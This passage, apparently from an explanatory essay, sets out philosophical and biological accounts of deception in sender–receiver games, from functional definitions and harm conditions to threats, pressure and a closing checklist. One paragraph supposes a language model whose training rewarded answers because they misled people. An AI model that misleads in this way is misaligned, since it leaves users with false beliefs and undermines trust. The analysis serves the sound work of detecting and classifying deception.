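Some deceivers do not benefit. Fallis's example is patients who lie to their doctors about diet, exercise or medication to avoid embarrassment, and may get the wrong treatment as a result. The drongo does benefit from misleading others, but it may not intend to mislead them. To cover both cases, Fallis proposes that disinformation is misleading information whose *function* is to mislead. It can have this function because someone designed it to mislead, or because its source systematically benefits when it misleads.

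Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, develop a similar account for biology. A trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait exists, as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. A capuchin monkey that gives an alarm call because it mistakenly thinks it has seen a predator is not deceiving the others, since these calls exist because of the times they were accurate. But calls that have spread because they scare rivals away from food have the function of misleading.

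Birch objects that Artiga and Paternotte's account may be too broad because it doesn't specify what counts as misinformation. If we use Skyrms's test for misinformation, the account can classify a useful but ambiguous signal as deceptive. We can avoid this problem by instead requiring that the signal make the receiver's beliefs less accurate.

A signal's function depends on its history, so a transcript of one conversation will rarely reveal it. For language models, the training record may help. If training rewarded certain answers because they misled people, their misleading effect is not an accident, regardless of any intent. If training rewarded them for another reason, such as sounding fluent, the effect may be a by-product.

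### Harm to the receiver

White lies are the main reason not to require that a signal harm the receiver to count as deceptive. A teacher may tell a student that their essay is not the worst in the class when it is, to spare the student's feelings. The student is better off but still deceived. Fallis and Lewis add that harm to the receiver does not explain why the sender sends the signal, so it cannot help distinguish deception from accident.

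Birch offers a possible animal example. Adult pied babblers, birds of southern Africa, give a "purr call" when they feed their young, who learn to associate the call with food. After an alarm, adults give the same call without any food, and the fledglings follow them away from the predator. The call misleads them about food but may save their lives.

Harm is also hard to measure. Artiga and Paternotte cite a chimpanzee, Yeroen, who hurt his hand in a fight with a rival and then limped only when the rival was near. This looks like deception, although nobody knows whether the rival lost anything. In Game 1, the misled male earns 8 instead of the 10 he would have earned without a signal, but males average 8.7 with the signals and 6.7 without them. Whether the signals harm males depends on whether we look at one encounter or the average over all of them.

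According to Birch, biologists often count a signal as deceptive only if it does harm. They want to avoid attributing false statements to animals, and without some further condition their definitions would cover too many harmless signals. An accuracy score addresses the first concern, since biologists can use it to measure whether a signal misled the receiver without treating the signal as a statement.

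### Signals that more frequent use would undermine

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith instead calls a use of a signal deceptive if it would undermine the arrangement between senders and receivers if it became more common, unlike uses that help to sustain the arrangement. False alarms are often deceptive in this sense, because animals that hear too many of them may stop fleeing.

Fallis and Lewis turn the proposal into a test of whether the receiver's current response would stop being the best one if the sender used the signal more often in a given state. The misleading signal in Game 1 does not undermine anything by this test. Even if amphibious females always sent A, the male's credences after it would be (7/16, 9/16, 0), and the beach would still be his best choice. The misleading signal in Game 3 does not undermine anything either, since males could do no better than their current response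 even if every amphibious female imitated the terrestrial signal.

Signal B in Game 1 causes the opposite problem. It informs the male when an amphibious female sends it, but the test counts it as deceptive because sending it more often would make males stop going to the beach. If amphibious females sent B more than 8/9 of the time, it would be so informative that males would do better to choose the water, as they would without any signal.

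*Deception in Sender–Receiver Games* (2015), an earlier paper by Martínez, also argues against Godfrey-Smith's condition. It describes games in which deceptive signals don't undermine communication, however frequent they are. Fallis and Lewis reach the same conclusion but dispute one of the paper's examples. The condition is still a useful clue, because people who deceive too often tend to lose their audience.

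### Departures from common usage

Suppose someone says "dog" while pointing at a dog four times out of five and at a tree the fifth time. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* notes that this could be a word for dogs that the speaker sometimes uses to lie, or a word that means "probably a dog, possibly a tree". How other people use the word would help decide which it is.

Gregory McWhirter makes this comparison part of the definition of deception in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication* (2016). Suppose receivers know how senders use a signal on average, but not how each sender uses it. A sender "misuses" the signal if a receiver who knew that sender's habits would give the true state more credence, and some false state less, than a receiver who knows only the average. McWhirter counts misuse as deception if it also meets Skyrms's conditions on benefit and harm.

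McWhirter's definition fits many ordinary lies well. A false "I love you" misleads people because most people who say it mean it. But if every female in Game 1 follows the same mixed strategy, nobody departs from common usage, so none of their signals can be deceptive under this definition. The same is true of the misleading signal in Game 3.

A misused signal can also inform the receiver. Suppose a signal normally moves receivers' credences in three states from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), but one sender always uses it in the first two states and never in the third. If the first state is true, a receiver who knows only the average use gains 0.263 bits. A receiver who knew this sender's habits would have a credence of 1/2 in the true state and gain 0.585 bits. This sender has misused the signal by being more precise than everyone else. In effect, McWhirter's definition changes the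 baseline from the prior to what a better-informed receiver would believe.

### Misleading signals in a fair arrangement

Martínez accepts that misleading a receiver for one's own benefit captures much of what people mean by deception, but he objects to describing every such case as manipulation. In *Deception as Cooperation*, he treats the sender and receiver as joint managers of a channel that turns states into acts. Because their interests differ, there may be no arrangement that suits both perfectly.

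In Game 1, the best arrangement for females has terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal, so that males take them all to the beach. Females then earn 10 and males 8.7 on average. In the best arrangement for males, females reveal enough for each male to choose his favourite place. Males then earn 10 and females 4.7. Martínez constructs a compromise exactly halfway between the two, with averages of 7.3 for females and 9.3 for males:

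- Terrestrial females send "land" 30% of the time and "beach" 70% of the time.
- Amphibious females send "water" 70% of the time and "beach" 30% of the time.
- Aquatic females always send "water".
- Males go where the signal indicates.

When an amphibious female sends "beach", the male's credences become (0.7, 0.3, 0). The signal is deceptive under Skyrms's definition because it lowers the male's credence in the truth, raises her payoff from 2 to 10, and leaves him worse off. Martínez finds it awkward to call this manipulation when the whole arrangement is designed to be fair.

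A test based on accuracy gain resolves only part of this objection. In the best arrangement for females, the shared signal only rules out a false state, like the empty cup in the shell game, so it does not mislead the male. But in the compromise, "beach" lowers his credence that the female is amphibious from 1/3 to 0.3 when she is, a loss of 0.152 bits, and this is also a loss under the Brier and spherical rules. Fallis and Lewis's stricter benefit condition does not exclude the signal either, because the amphibious female gets a higher payoff from "beach" than from "water".

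On average, the compromise adds 0.737 bits per encounter for a male who knows the females' habits, and 0.168 bits even when the female is amphibious. So although one of its signals sometimes misleads, the compromise as a whole informs males. It also shares the benefits fairly, but accuracy scores would not show this because they do not include payoffs.

The misleading signal is also avoidable. Females could reveal their type every time, and males could agree to go to the beach with 70% of terrestrial females and 30% of amphibious ones. The acts and payoffs would be the same, but males would gain 1.585 bits in every encounter. However, males would have to keep the agreement even when they knew they could do better by breaking it.

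Martínez adds that receivers have power too. Males can force the arrangement they prefer by refusing to go to the beach, so if the females' favourite arrangement is manipulative, the males' is too. *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”*, an online essay, agrees that both senders and receivers have power, but it distinguishes signals designed to reflect the facts that matter to a decision from signals designed to control someone else's decision. Its example of the second kind is a health agency advising the public against buying masks so that doctors will have enough.

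### Threats and pressure

Someone can control another person's decisions without making that person's beliefs less accurate. Suppose a shopkeeper has a credence of 0.01 that a gang will burn down the shop if the shopkeeper refuses to pay. A gang member threatens to do so and means it. The shopkeeper's credence rises to 0.9, a gain of 6.49 bits, and the shopkeeper pays. If the threat had been a bluff, the shopkeeper's credence in the truth would have fallen from 0.99 to 0.1, a loss of 3.31 bits. The sincere threat therefore scores as highly informative and the bluff as misleading, although both get the money through fear.

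Animals also send informative signals that drive others away. Fallis and Lewis mention hawks, whose aggressive displays alert competitors to their willingness to fight. If the hawk would have fought, a competitor that retreats has learned something true.

Pressure can also change what people do without changing their beliefs about the facts being scored. Suppose an employee saw the boss drive through a red light and has a credence of 0.95 that it was red. The boss demands a signed statement that the light was green, and the employee signs for fear of losing the job. The employee's credence is still 0.95, so the accuracy gain is zero, even though the employee would otherwise have said the light was red. Scoring the employee's beliefs about the job as well might not reveal anything wrong either, because the employee may be right that refusing would put the job at risk.

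Artiga and Paternotte describe an extreme biological example, in which parasites make small crustaceans swim at the surface instead of the bottom, where they would be safer from predators. The parasites control the crustaceans without needing to give them false information.

To detect such cases, researchers need to measure what people do as well as what they believe. If behavior changes a lot but beliefs change little, there is reason to look for pressure. When beliefs have changed, researchers can ask whether the sender only reported a danger or created it to get compliance.

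### A checklist for reaching a verdict

1. Choose the question, the baseline and the scoring rule, and compute the accuracy gain. If the gain over the prior is zero or positive, the signal did not mislead the receiver on that question, although the sender may have kept the receiver in the dark.
2. If the gain is negative but changes sign under another scoring rule or reference, report the disagreement instead of a single verdict.
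3. Look for evidence that the sender chose the signal because it would mislead. Useful evidence includes the sender's own beliefs, the response the sender predicted, and whether the sender changes the message for listeners who can check it. If the evidence is strong, call the signal intentionally deceptive.
4. If the sender has no such intentions, or nobody can establish them, find out why the signal persists. Compare its payoff with those of the available alternatives, including silence. If selection, learning or training has favoured the signal because it misleads, call it functionally deceptive. Departures from common usage, and uses that would fail if they became frequent, are reasons to investigate further.
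5. If the evidence points to a mistake or a by-product, call the signal misleading but not deceptive. If there is too little evidence to tell, say that it misled and leave the question of deception open.
6. Report harm to the receiver separately, and consider the whole arrangement before calling the sender exploitative.
7. Check for threats and pressure even if the accuracy gain in step 1 was positive or zero.
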